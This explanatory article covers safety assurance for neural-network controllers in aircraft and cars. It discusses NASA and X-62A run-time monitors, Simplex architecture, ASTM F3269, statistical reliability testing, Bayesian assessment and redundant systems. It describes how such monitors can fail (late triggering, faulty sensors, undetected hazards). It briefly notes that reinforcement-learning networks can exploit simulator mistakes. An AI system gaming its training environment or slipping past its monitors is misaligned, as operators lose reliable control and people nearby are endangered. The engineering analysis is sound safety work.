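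The second-generation system, which flew from 2006, adapted during the flight. Software calculated how a healthy aircraft should respond to the pilot's stick, then compared this with the measured response. Three small networks, for pitch, roll and yaw, added corrections to reduce the difference. Each correction was a weighted sum:

correction = w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + w₃b₃ + …

The b values came from sensor readings and control commands, and the w values were the network's weights. The software adjusted each weight eighty times a second according to the remaining error and the corresponding input. It ignored small errors so that the network would not adapt constantly. A damping term kept the weights from growing too large.

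*Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* (Larson, Burken and colleagues, 2009) cites a mathematical proof that the network's weights and the error stay within bounds. An aircraft can meet these bounds and still be difficult to fly, and the test flights showed why this matters.

NASA simulated two kinds of damage. One changed the signal that moves the canards, which made the aircraft less stable. The other froze the left stabilator, one of the two tail surfaces that control both pitch and roll. Pulling the stick back then produced only half the expected pitching force and also rolled the aircraft.

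Two pilots rated the aircraft on the Cooper-Harper scale, which runs from 1 (excellent) to 10 (uncontrollable). The table shows some of their ratings for holding a precise position, which Bomben, Smolka and colleagues reported in *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*.

| Simulated damage and task | Pilot | No damage | Damage, network off | Damage, network on |
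|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canard signal reversed and halved, formation flight | A | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Canard signal reversed and halved, formation flight | B | 1.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Stabilator frozen at its normal position, formation flight | A | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Stabilator frozen at its normal position, formation flight | B | 2 | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| Stabilator frozen 2 degrees away, following a turning aircraft | B | 1 | 2.5 in pitch, 3 in roll | 6 in both |

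The network helped with the canard failure but gave no consistent improvement with the frozen stabilator. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes's *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* reports that the network generally improved the pitch response in formation flight, but also seemed to encourage pilot-induced oscillation in roll, in which the pilot's corrections fall out of step with the aircraft's motion and keep it rocking from side to side.

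The pilots' own learning made the network's contribution hard to measure. With the network off both times, Pilot A rated one stabilator failure 5 for precise flying at first and 3 on a later flight, having learned to compensate by moving the stick diagonally. Bomben and colleagues suggest using guest pilots who have not practised on milder failures.

### How NASA limited the network's authority

The aircraft's main flight controls had four redundant channels, but the network ran on a single computer. A fault in that computer could have moved a control surface rapidly to its limit and held it there. NASA therefore put the safety monitors in the redundant flight-control computers, where a fault in the network's computer could not disable them.

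The first monitor compared speed, height, acceleration and other measurements with fixed limits. If any measurement went outside its limits, the monitor disconnected the network and restored the conventional control laws. In simulation, the monitor acted too late to stop a violent pitch-up. It disconnected the network at 6 g (six times the acceleration of gravity), but the aircraft's momentum carried it to about 10.5 g. In a simulated roll fault, the monitor never acted because the sideways acceleration stayed below its limit, even though the motion was unacceptable.

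Larson and colleagues then added a "floating limiter", which also monitored the network's commands. It allowed rapid changes within a narrow window that slowly followed the command. A command that kept moving in one direction soon reached the edge of the window. The limiter then slowed the command, stopped the network from learning and, if the command stayed at the edge for a fraction of a second, disconnected the network. In the same pitch-up simulation, the aircraft reached only about 2.3 g.

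The pilots could disengage the system themselves in three ways. Engaging it with a simulated failure took up to 14 switch and button presses, and the control room had to approve each selection. The engineers also limited the size of the network's weights and restricted the tests to altitudes of 15,000 to 35,000 feet and speeds below 95% of the speed of sound.

The on-board monitor could not check for every hazard. Unusual combinations of control-surface positions can overload the airframe, but the software that predicted these loads needed too much memory for the flight-control processor and was not accurate enough. NASA instead chose manoeuvres whose worst predicted load was at most 70% of the design limit, and control-room staff watched the loads during the flight.

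The flights continued into 2008, according to *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (2026). NASA began a follow-on project in 2009 to find adaptive controllers that were easier to understand and verify.

### Dogfights with the X-62A

The X-62A is a modified two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force uses to test experimental controllers. In December 2022, machine-learning software from a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, flew the aircraft. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) says the software went from simulated dogfights to a real aircraft in less than three years.

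The networks learned largely through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. A network flies a simulated aircraft and receives a reward for a good result, such as getting behind an opponent. Training then adjusts the network's weights to make the actions that led to the reward more likely. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* describes extensive training of this kind for the company's X-62A software.

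A network trained this way can learn to exploit mistakes in the simulator, and its tactics may fail in a real aircraft. Flight tests are needed to find where the simulator and the aircraft differ. In later X-62A tests, Lockheed Martin tried software that monitors how closely the network's behaviour in flight matches its behaviour in simulation, according to The Aviationist (2026).

DefenseScoop (2024) reports that the X-62A made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, and then flew against a crewed F-16. The team made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software during the campaign. Re-verifying a conventional flight-control program after every change would have been very slow. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory credits the aircraft's safety system with letting the team update a network and fly it again within hours.

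According to The Air Current, that system monitors more than 200 limits and dates from the late 1990s, long before the networks were installed. When the aircraft approaches a limit, the system disengages the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and hands control to a safety pilot.

Air-combat training rules limit how close and how low aircraft may fly. The X-62A team also raised the difficulty in stages, starting with defensive manoeuvres before allowing nose-to-nose approaches. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* reports that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, two aircraft on a collision course at that distance would have had just over a second before impact. The safety pilots could switch off the AI at any time but never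 needed to during the dogfights.

The Air Force and DARPA would not say how often the AI won. According to Defense News (2024), they said they wanted to show that they could test such software safely in air combat. Twenty-one flights are far too few to show that a network seldom makes a dangerous mistake, but the tests did not rely on that claim.

The networks have since taken on more of the task. AVweb's *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* reports that in April 2026 an AI system used live data from an infrared sensor to fly 27 intercepts of a crewed jet in eight flights. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*, the system also locked onto the targets itself, which people had done in the earlier dogfights.

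### Saab and Helsing's Gripen E flights

Saab tested an AI pilot called Centaur in the Gripen E, a current production fighter, on three flights between 28 May and 3 June 2025. The German company Helsing makes the software and trains it by reinforcement learning, according to GovConExec's *Saab Tests Helsing's AI Agent in Gripen E Fighter Jet*.

Breaking Defense's *In first, Saab tests AI-enabled combat capability on Gripen jets* reports that the pilot handed control to Centaur, which manoeuvred for combat beyond visual range and told the pilot when to fire. One test was against a real Gripen D. Saab varied the starting distances and speeds and switched off the data Centaur would normally receive from a command network, according to ASDNews' *Saab Achieves AI Milestone With Gripen E* (2025).

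Saab (2025) presented the flights as evidence that the Gripen E can be updated with new software quickly without neglecting safety. Three successful flights show that the integration worked, but they provide little evidence of how Centaur would behave in rare situations. Saab appears to have published much less about the limits on Centaur than the Air Force has about those on the X-62A.

### The Simplex architecture

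The general form of the American safety argument is older than these networks. Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed a design called Simplex in the 1990s for using complicated software that nobody could fully verify. It has three parts:

- The advanced controller does the job well but has not gone through full verification. In these aircraft, it is the neural network.
- The recovery controller does something much simpler, such as levelling the wings and climbing, and engineers can verify it conventionally.
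- The run-time monitor checks the aircraft many times a second and decides which controller to use.

The monitor has to switch to the recovery controller while that controller can still save the aircraft. Engineers call a situation recoverable if the recovery controller would keep the aircraft safe from then on by taking over immediately. The monitor lets the network act for one more cycle only if the aircraft will still be recoverable at the end of that cycle, whatever the network commands. Otherwise, the recovery controller takes over at once.

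If the flight begins in a recoverable situation, it therefore remains in one after every cycle. This argument assumes only that the network cannot move the control surfaces further or faster than the hardware allows, so it holds regardless of the network's training or accuracy. A similar argument supports the monitor for an industrial plant where a network controls the process.

A monitor can check whether an aircraft is able to recover by simulating the recovery from its current position. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes software that checks whether the simulated recovery reaches a known safe condition without breaking a limit. The researchers tested a related monitor in an X-62A simulation in which a network trained by reinforcement learning flew towards another aircraft.

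A monitor can also correct commands gradually instead of switching abruptly. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports a week of flights in which software blended the X-62A pilot's commands with those of a backup controller. The software completed all 14 planned tests, including some in which the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. Because a person supplied the commands, the flights tested the monitor but not its use with a network, although a pilot trying to break the limits is a demanding substitute for a network.

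### ASTM F3269

Aviation has a published standard for this approach, ASTM F3269. The first edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2017), covered only uncrewed aircraft. The second, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), drops that restriction from its title and offers run-time assurance as an alternative to assurance at the design stage. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) explains that the approach is appealing because the surrounding architecture is meant to keep any unexpected behavior of the learned component from affecting safety.

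AI Standards Hub's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) still requires verification of the monitor and the recovery controller, which have to meet the assurance level set by the safety assessment. If their failure could destroy an airliner, they would normally need DAL A. Reaching DAL A is more realistic for them than for a network, because engineers can write requirements for a height limit or a pull-up and trace them to code.

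The network's quality still matters because, as in an industrial plant, a worse network triggers its protection more often. Suppose a network in an airliner would cause a crash once in ten flight hours without protection. To stay within the FAA's ceiling for catastrophic failures, the monitor and recovery controller together could fail on no more than one in 100 million of those occasions.

### An example: pulling out of a dive

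Suppose a network is flying a fighter at 200 metres per second in a 30-degree dive, and the aircraft must stay above a minimum altitude. It takes one second for the monitor to react and the aircraft to begin responding, and then the recovery controller pulls up at 5 g.

During the delay, the aircraft loses height at 200 × sin 30° = 100 metres per second, so it drops 100 metres. It then follows a curve until it is level. About 1 g of the pull only supports the aircraft's weight, which leaves 4 g to bend its path upwards. The total height needed is approximately

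height = v × sin θ × t + v² × (1 − cos θ) ÷ ((n − 1) × g)

where v is the speed, θ the dive angle, t the delay, n the pull-up in g and g the acceleration of gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. The second part comes to about 137 metres, so the monitor must act about 240 metres above the floor.

The answer changes considerably with the conditions, as the table shows by altering one at a time.

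| Condition | Height at which the monitor must act |
|---|---|
| Original example | About 240 m |
| Delay of 2 seconds | About 340 m |
| Speed of 250 m/s | About 340 m |
| Pull-up limited to 3 g | About 370 m |
| Dive of 60 degrees | About 680 m |

The network may also make the dive worse before the recovery begins. If it steepens the dive from 30 to 35 degrees during the one-second delay, the height needed rises from about 240 to 290 metres. A monitor has to allow for the worst command the network could give in that time, but too much margin will make it keep interrupting safe low-level flight. NASA had a similar problem when its floating limiter disengaged the network a few times during aggressive flying.

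The calculation is simple enough for an assessor to check by hand. A real monitor would also need to account for hills ahead, bank angle, changing speed and how quickly the aircraft can reach 5 g, but accounting for these doesn't require explaining why the network dived.

### What can defeat the monitor

A monitor depends on accurate measurements. If the altimeter in the example reads 100 metres too high, the monitor acts when the aircraft is only 140 metres above the floor. After the one-second delay, the aircraft is 40 metres above the floor but needs 137 metres to level out. Redundant sensors reduce this danger unless the same fault affects all of them.

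A run-time monitor also depends on a recovery that always works. The F-15 could return to its conventional control laws, and the X-62A could return to a safety pilot. The F-15's damage was simulated, so NASA's pilots got back a healthy aircraft when the network was disconnected. The network was added because the conventional controls might be unable to fly an aircraft with real damage, and in that case disconnecting the network could cause a crash.

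An uncrewed combat aircraft has no pilot on board to take over, so its recovery controller has to keep the aircraft flying safely until the network can resume control or the aircraft can land. Flying straight and level might be enough over an empty test range, but it could make the aircraft an easy target in combat.

The monitor also protects only against hazards its designers accounted for. The F-15 network worsened some of the pilots' ratings while the aircraft stayed within its limits. Limits on acceleration can prevent structural damage, but they do not ensure that an aircraft is easy to control.

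### Ground collision and pedestrians

A run-time monitor is well suited to preventing ground collisions because the danger depends on height, speed, direction and terrain, all of which conventional sensors and maps can supply. The US Air Force's F-16s already use an automatic ground-collision avoidance system that pulls the aircraft up when the pilot does not. This system does not need a neural network.

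A similar rule for a car is just as easy to calculate. At 50 kilometres an hour, with a one-second delay and braking at 8 metres per second squared, a car needs about 26 metres to stop. A monitor could therefore brake whenever a pedestrian was in the car's path and less than 26 metres away. Detecting the pedestrian is the difficult part. A monitor that relied on the driving network to do this would miss any pedestrian the network missed, and a second network would need its own safety argument.

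Lidar or radar can help by detecting an obstacle without identifying it. A monitor that braked for every such obstacle would also stop for a drifting plastic bag, and it would not react to a child on the pavement about to run into the road. The monitor could prevent some of the network's mistakes, but it could not justify leaving the network unverified.

Choosing a target in combat is also a recognition problem. A monitor can keep an uncrewed fighter above the ground or inside a boundary, but it cannot determine from height and speed whether another aircraft is hostile. The Air Force reserves that decision for a person. When a prototype of Anduril's CCA fired a live missile at a simulated target in July 2026, its software received the target data and a human operator authorised the shot, according to Primary Ignition's *Air Force CCA Program Gets Names, Targets 500 Aircraft by 2032* (2026).

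## What testing and redundancy can show about rare failures

A run-time monitor cannot catch every mistake made by a network that recognises pedestrians or aircraft, so the network's makers need evidence that its dangerous mistakes are rare. The most direct evidence is a long period of use without a dangerous mistake, and the period must be longer if they want to claim a lower failure rate.

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each hour, independently of what happened in other hours. Its chance of getting through n hours without a failure is

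(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

A system with a failure rate of p per hour has a 5% chance of running n hours without a failure when pn equals ln 20, which is almost exactly 3. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, the makers therefore need about 3/p hours without a failure. The 95% means that a system with a failure rate of p or worse would have had at most a 5% chance of running that long without a failure. The same rule works for failure rates per mile, flight or patient.

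The table applies the rule to the FAA's ceilings for airliner systems. The last column assumes 100 test aircraft that each fly 1,000 hours a year.

| Class of failure | Ceiling per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for 100 aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 11 days |
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 3 years |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 300 years |
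| Catastrophic | 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 30,000 years |

A single aircraft would have to fly continuously for about 340,000 years to support the claim in the last row. Any failure during the test would lengthen it.

### Why debugging and faster tests do not help enough

Engineers faced this problem long before anyone proposed neural networks for aircraft. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system that is allowed to fail on only one in a billion ten-hour missions. On average, a single copy would have to be tested for 1.14 million years before it failed, and even with 10,000 copies the first failure would take 114 years.

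Butler and Finelli of NASA also asked whether fixing bugs would shorten the test. In data from an earlier experiment, one program's probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six recorded stages of debugging. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required reliability. Finding the last one would take about 340,000 years, because each remaining bug causes failures less often than the one before.

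Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. They also calculate that an assessor who starts with no opinion about the failure rate and then sees 1,000 hours without a failure should expect an even chance of another 1,000 failure-free hours. To expect an even chance of a billion more, the assessor would need to have already seen a billion hours without a failure.

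Tests can sometimes run faster than real time. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the million-year test would take about 16 months. This approach saves no time for flight-control software, which receives ten or more inputs a second, or for a network that analyses a stream of camera images.

Developers can run many simulations in parallel, but these measure only the failure rate in the simulator. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) argues that testing with simulated and staged traffic scenarios needs sounder rules for deciding when to stop, estimating the remaining risk and justifying claims that a simulation is realistic.

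Littlewood and Strigini advised designing systems so that no piece of software has to be so reliable. Under British nuclear guidelines of the time, assessors were never to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. By the 3/p rule, a feasible test of 30,000 demands without a failure would support that figure. Separate protection then has to provide the rest of the plant's safety.

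### Road deaths and driverless miles

People die on American roads much more often than airliners are allowed to suffer catastrophic failures, so testing driverless cars against human drivers is more realistic. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation used that rate in a 2016 study to calculate that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they are at least as safe as human drivers. A test fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles an hour around the clock would take more than 12 years to cover that distance.

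Waymo's taxis had driven 271 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026. At more than 4 million miles a week, by early July they should have passed the 275 million needed. But that total is enough only if nobody has died in a crash involving one of the cars. The next table extends the calculation to records with deaths.

| Deaths so far | Miles needed to show a death rate no higher than the 2013 average |
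|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | About 435 million |
| 2 | About 580 million |
| 3 | About 710 million |

Waymo's record includes three crashes with a serious injury or death. If even one of them was fatal, 271 million miles are too few to support the claim, whoever caused the crash. About three deaths would be expected if humans drove the same distance, so one death would suggest that the taxis' rate is about a third of the human rate, but with too much uncertainty to rule out that the two rates are equal.

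A claim of greater safety takes longer to support. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) report in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that the RAND study estimated that demonstrating a death rate 20% below that of human drivers would take about 5 billion miles, allowing for the deaths that would occur during those miles.

### Adding what is known before the test

Bayesian inference can include what the developers learned about the car before the test, which the 3/p rule leaves out. An assessor starts with a prior, a description of how likely each possible failure rate seems, and updates it as results come in. However, nobody can justify a complete prior for a new car, and a convenient guess may make the result too optimistic.

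Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to state only the few beliefs that the evidence supports. It then finds the least favourable conclusion across all priors consistent with those beliefs.

In an example from Zhao and colleagues, developers aim for a self-driving car with one hundredth of the death rate of human driving. Simulation, verification and other evidence make the assessor 90% confident that they have succeeded, but the assessor has no view about how the other 10% of the probability is spread across higher death rates. In the worst case, all of it lies just above the human rate, because testing would soon expose a much more dangerous car.

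The assessor starts with odds of 9 to 1 that the car has met its target, and needs 19 to 1 for 95% confidence. Over 69 million miles, a car that had met the target would have a 99% chance of causing no deaths, compared with 47% for a car with the human death rate. A record of no deaths is therefore about 2.1 times as likely if the car has met its target, which raises the odds from 9 to 1 to about 19 to 1. With this prior, the assessor needs 69 million miles without a death instead of 275 million.

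For a record without deaths, the general formula is

n = ln[(c ÷ (1 − c)) × ((1 − θ) ÷ θ)] ÷ (p − ε)

where n is the number of miles, c the confidence required, θ the prior confidence that the car has met its target, ε the target death rate and p the rate claimed. The result depends heavily on θ:

| Prior confidence that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers | Death-free miles needed |
|---|---|
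| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | About 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | None |

An assessor who starts out 95% confident that the car meets the target needs no road test, because 95% is the confidence required. The method makes this initial confidence explicit, but someone still has to justify it. The method also can't support a claim that the car is safer than the target, however many miles it drives without a failure.

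Deaths count heavily in this calculation because a car that met its target would hardly ever cause one. Zhao and colleagues calculate that, after one death and with 90% prior confidence, the makers would need 3.9 billion miles to claim a rate of about 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles. An ordinary Bayesian calculation that initially treats all failure rates as equally likely would give a requirement of 1.15 billion miles.

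Testing can support more modest claims. If a farm or factory vehicle is allowed to fail once in 1,000 miles, and there is 90% confidence before testing that it meets a target of once in 10,000, the formula requires about 830 failure-free miles. The 3/p rule requires 3,000.

### Where the prior confidence could come from

*A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) applies the method to neural networks and suggests formal proof as one source of prior confidence. Suppose a tool proves that a network's answers stay the same in small regions around correctly classified inputs. If these regions cover all but one in 10,000 of the inputs the network will receive, its error rate should be no higher than one in 10,000. The assessor must then estimate the probability, perhaps 90%, that the tool is right and that every input in a region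 should get the same answer.

This could work for a network with a few physical inputs, such as the ACAS Xu prototypes. For camera images, nobody knows what share of future scenes the proved regions cover. Zhao, Banks and colleagues acknowledge that turning development evidence into a justified confidence figure is an open problem. They expect that assessors will have to rely partly on expert judgement and records of similar networks.

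Records of similar projects provide little help at present. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a development method has succeeded n times out of n, an assessor with no other information should give the next project a chance of success of

(n + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

If eight self-driving car designs in a row had each achieved a hundredth of the human death rate, that record would justify 90% confidence that the next design will too. But to know that even one of those earlier designs had done so, its makers would need about 27.5 billion miles of driving without a death. The same difficulty applies to learning assurance in aviation.

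Zhao, Salako and colleagues place more hope in simple safety subsystems that do not use machine learning, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop. Engineers can judge how reliable these subsystems are from experience with similar equipment. Like other run-time monitors, however, they help only with dangers they can detect without the network.

### How detailed the failure records must be

A cautious calculation can still mislead if the records leave out the type of failure. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a monitor that either allows a driverless car's planned path or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. As long as there are no failures, the assessor needs the same number of correct decisions whether or not the records distinguish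 the two types of failure.

The type of a single failure can completely change an assessor's conclusion. Suppose the assessor believes only that the monitor's total failure rate is above zero and probably meets the target. A monitor that meets the target might never intervene needlessly but very occasionally miss a danger. A single needless intervention rules out that possibility, and in the worst case the assessor's confidence drops to zero and never recovers. An assessor who knows that one failure occurred, but not its type, would calculate that a finite run of correct decisions is enough to restore confidence.

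The permanent loss of confidence comes from a very weak starting assumption and disappears if the assessor can justify a minimum rate for each type of failure. Salako and Muhammad also assume that investigators can tell which decisions were wrong. This is hard after an intervention, because nobody sees what would have happened without it.

### Evidence after a software change

All these calculations assume that the system stays the same. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a faulty repair can make software worse by any amount, so operating experience can give confidence in a repair only after the new version has run for a long time. Retraining a network creates the same problem.

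Zhao, Salako and colleagues calculated how much of the old evidence still counts after developers replace a car's software. They start with a car that has driven 69 million miles without a death, which was enough for the earlier claim. An assessor then judges how likely the new software is to be at least as safe as the old.

| Confidence that the new version is at least as safe | Further death-free miles needed |
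|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week would need about five weeks for the second row and ten months for the third. At 80%, a new version of a car with a good record needs more miles than the 69 million needed for a new car with 90% prior confidence. This is because the assessor in this table has no direct evidence that the new version meets the target, only a belief about how it compares with the old one. Development evidence about the new version would reduce the mileage.

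Waymo's 271 million miles come from many software versions. They are good evidence about how the company's service has performed, including its process for approving updates, but weaker evidence about the version now on the road. Waymo can release an update to a few cars first. Salako and Muhammad describe a formal version of this policy, developed by Bishop and colleagues, in which each period of safe operation justifies a slightly larger deployment.

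A change in conditions has a similar effect even if the software stays the same. Suppose a car has one serious failure per million miles on clear roads and 20 per million in snow. It would average 1.2 failures per million miles in a city where 1% of the driving is in snow, and 4.8 in a city where 20% is. A fleet that had never driven in snow would provide no evidence for predicting this difference.

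### Multiplying two failure rates

If testing one system takes too long, developers can build two and hope that they seldom fail together. Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driver-assistance technology, has developed one perception system that uses only cameras and another that uses only radar and lidar. Mobileye argues that the failure rates of two independent systems multiply, so it can test each separately to a much less demanding level than the pair would require.

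If two systems each miss a dangerous obstacle once in 10,000 hours and their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour only once in 100 million hours. About 30,000 hours of testing without a miss would be enough to support the individual rate for each system, whereas testing the pair directly to support the joint rate would take 300 million hours.

The benefit shrinks quickly if some failures are shared. With a failure rate λ for each system and a share s of failures that affect both, the rate at which both fail is approximately

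sλ + ((1 − s)λ)²

| Share of failures that affect both systems | Both fail about once in |
|---|---|
| None | 100 million hours |
| 0.01% | 50 million hours |
| 0.1% | 9 million hours |
| 1% | 1 million hours |
| 10% | 100,000 hours |

If only 1% of failures are shared, the pair fails about 100 times as often as the product of the two systems' failure rates suggests, though still 100 times less often than either system alone. Reducing the independent failures further would make almost no difference, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the shared ones.

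Multiplying the two systems' failure probabilities also works only for missed obstacles, and only if the car brakes when either system detects something. The false alarm rates then add, so two systems that each raise one false alarm in 10,000 hours would together cause needless braking once in 5,000 hours. If the car brakes only when both detect something, false alarms become rare, but the rates of missed obstacles add instead.

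### Why separate systems fail together

Programmers tried the same idea with conventional software by having several teams write the same program and combining the versions' outputs by vote. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 separately written versions on a million inputs. Butler and Finelli report that the versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average. If they had failed independently, two or more should have failed together on at most about 170 of the million inputs. They failed together far more often, enough to reject independence at the 99% confidence level.

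Redundant systems can fail on the same input because their programmers made the same mistakes. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this can also happen when the teams have nothing in common, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose two such networks each miss a pedestrian in one scene out of 1,000. If every scene were equally difficult, both would miss the pedestrian in one scene out of a million. Now suppose that all the misses occur in the hardest 1% of scenes, where each network misses the pedestrian in one scene out of ten. Each network still fails in one scene out of 1,000 overall, but both fail together in one scene out of 10,000, which is 100 times as often.

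Cameras and radar are more likely to fail separately than two networks that analyse the same pictures, because glare affects only the cameras. But heavy rain can impair both cameras and lidar, and a person partly hidden behind a parked van is hard for any sensor to detect. Developers can also introduce shared errors by training both systems on the same labels, using the same map for both, or leaving the same unusual object out of both datasets. Mobileye does not appear to have published how often its two systems fail on the same scene, so outsiders cannot check whether multiplying their failure rates is justified.

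A short test also cannot establish how often redundant software versions fail together. Butler and Finelli imagine two versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours. Engineers who tested them for 100 years would have more than a 90% chance of seeing no joint failure. They might then assume that the versions fail independently and claim one joint failure in about 10 billion hours, which is about 1,000 times the true interval.

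The 3/p rule gives the evidence needed for a design like Mobileye's. To show that fewer than 1% of one system's failures are shared, engineers would have to examine about 300 of its failures and find that the other system worked every time. At one failure in 10,000 hours, that takes 3 million hours of driving, or 15 weeks for a fleet covering 4 million miles a week at 20 miles an hour. The claim of one joint failure in 50 million hours requires a share below 0.01%. To show that, the same fleet would need 300 million hours, or almost 29 years, during which neither system could change significantly.
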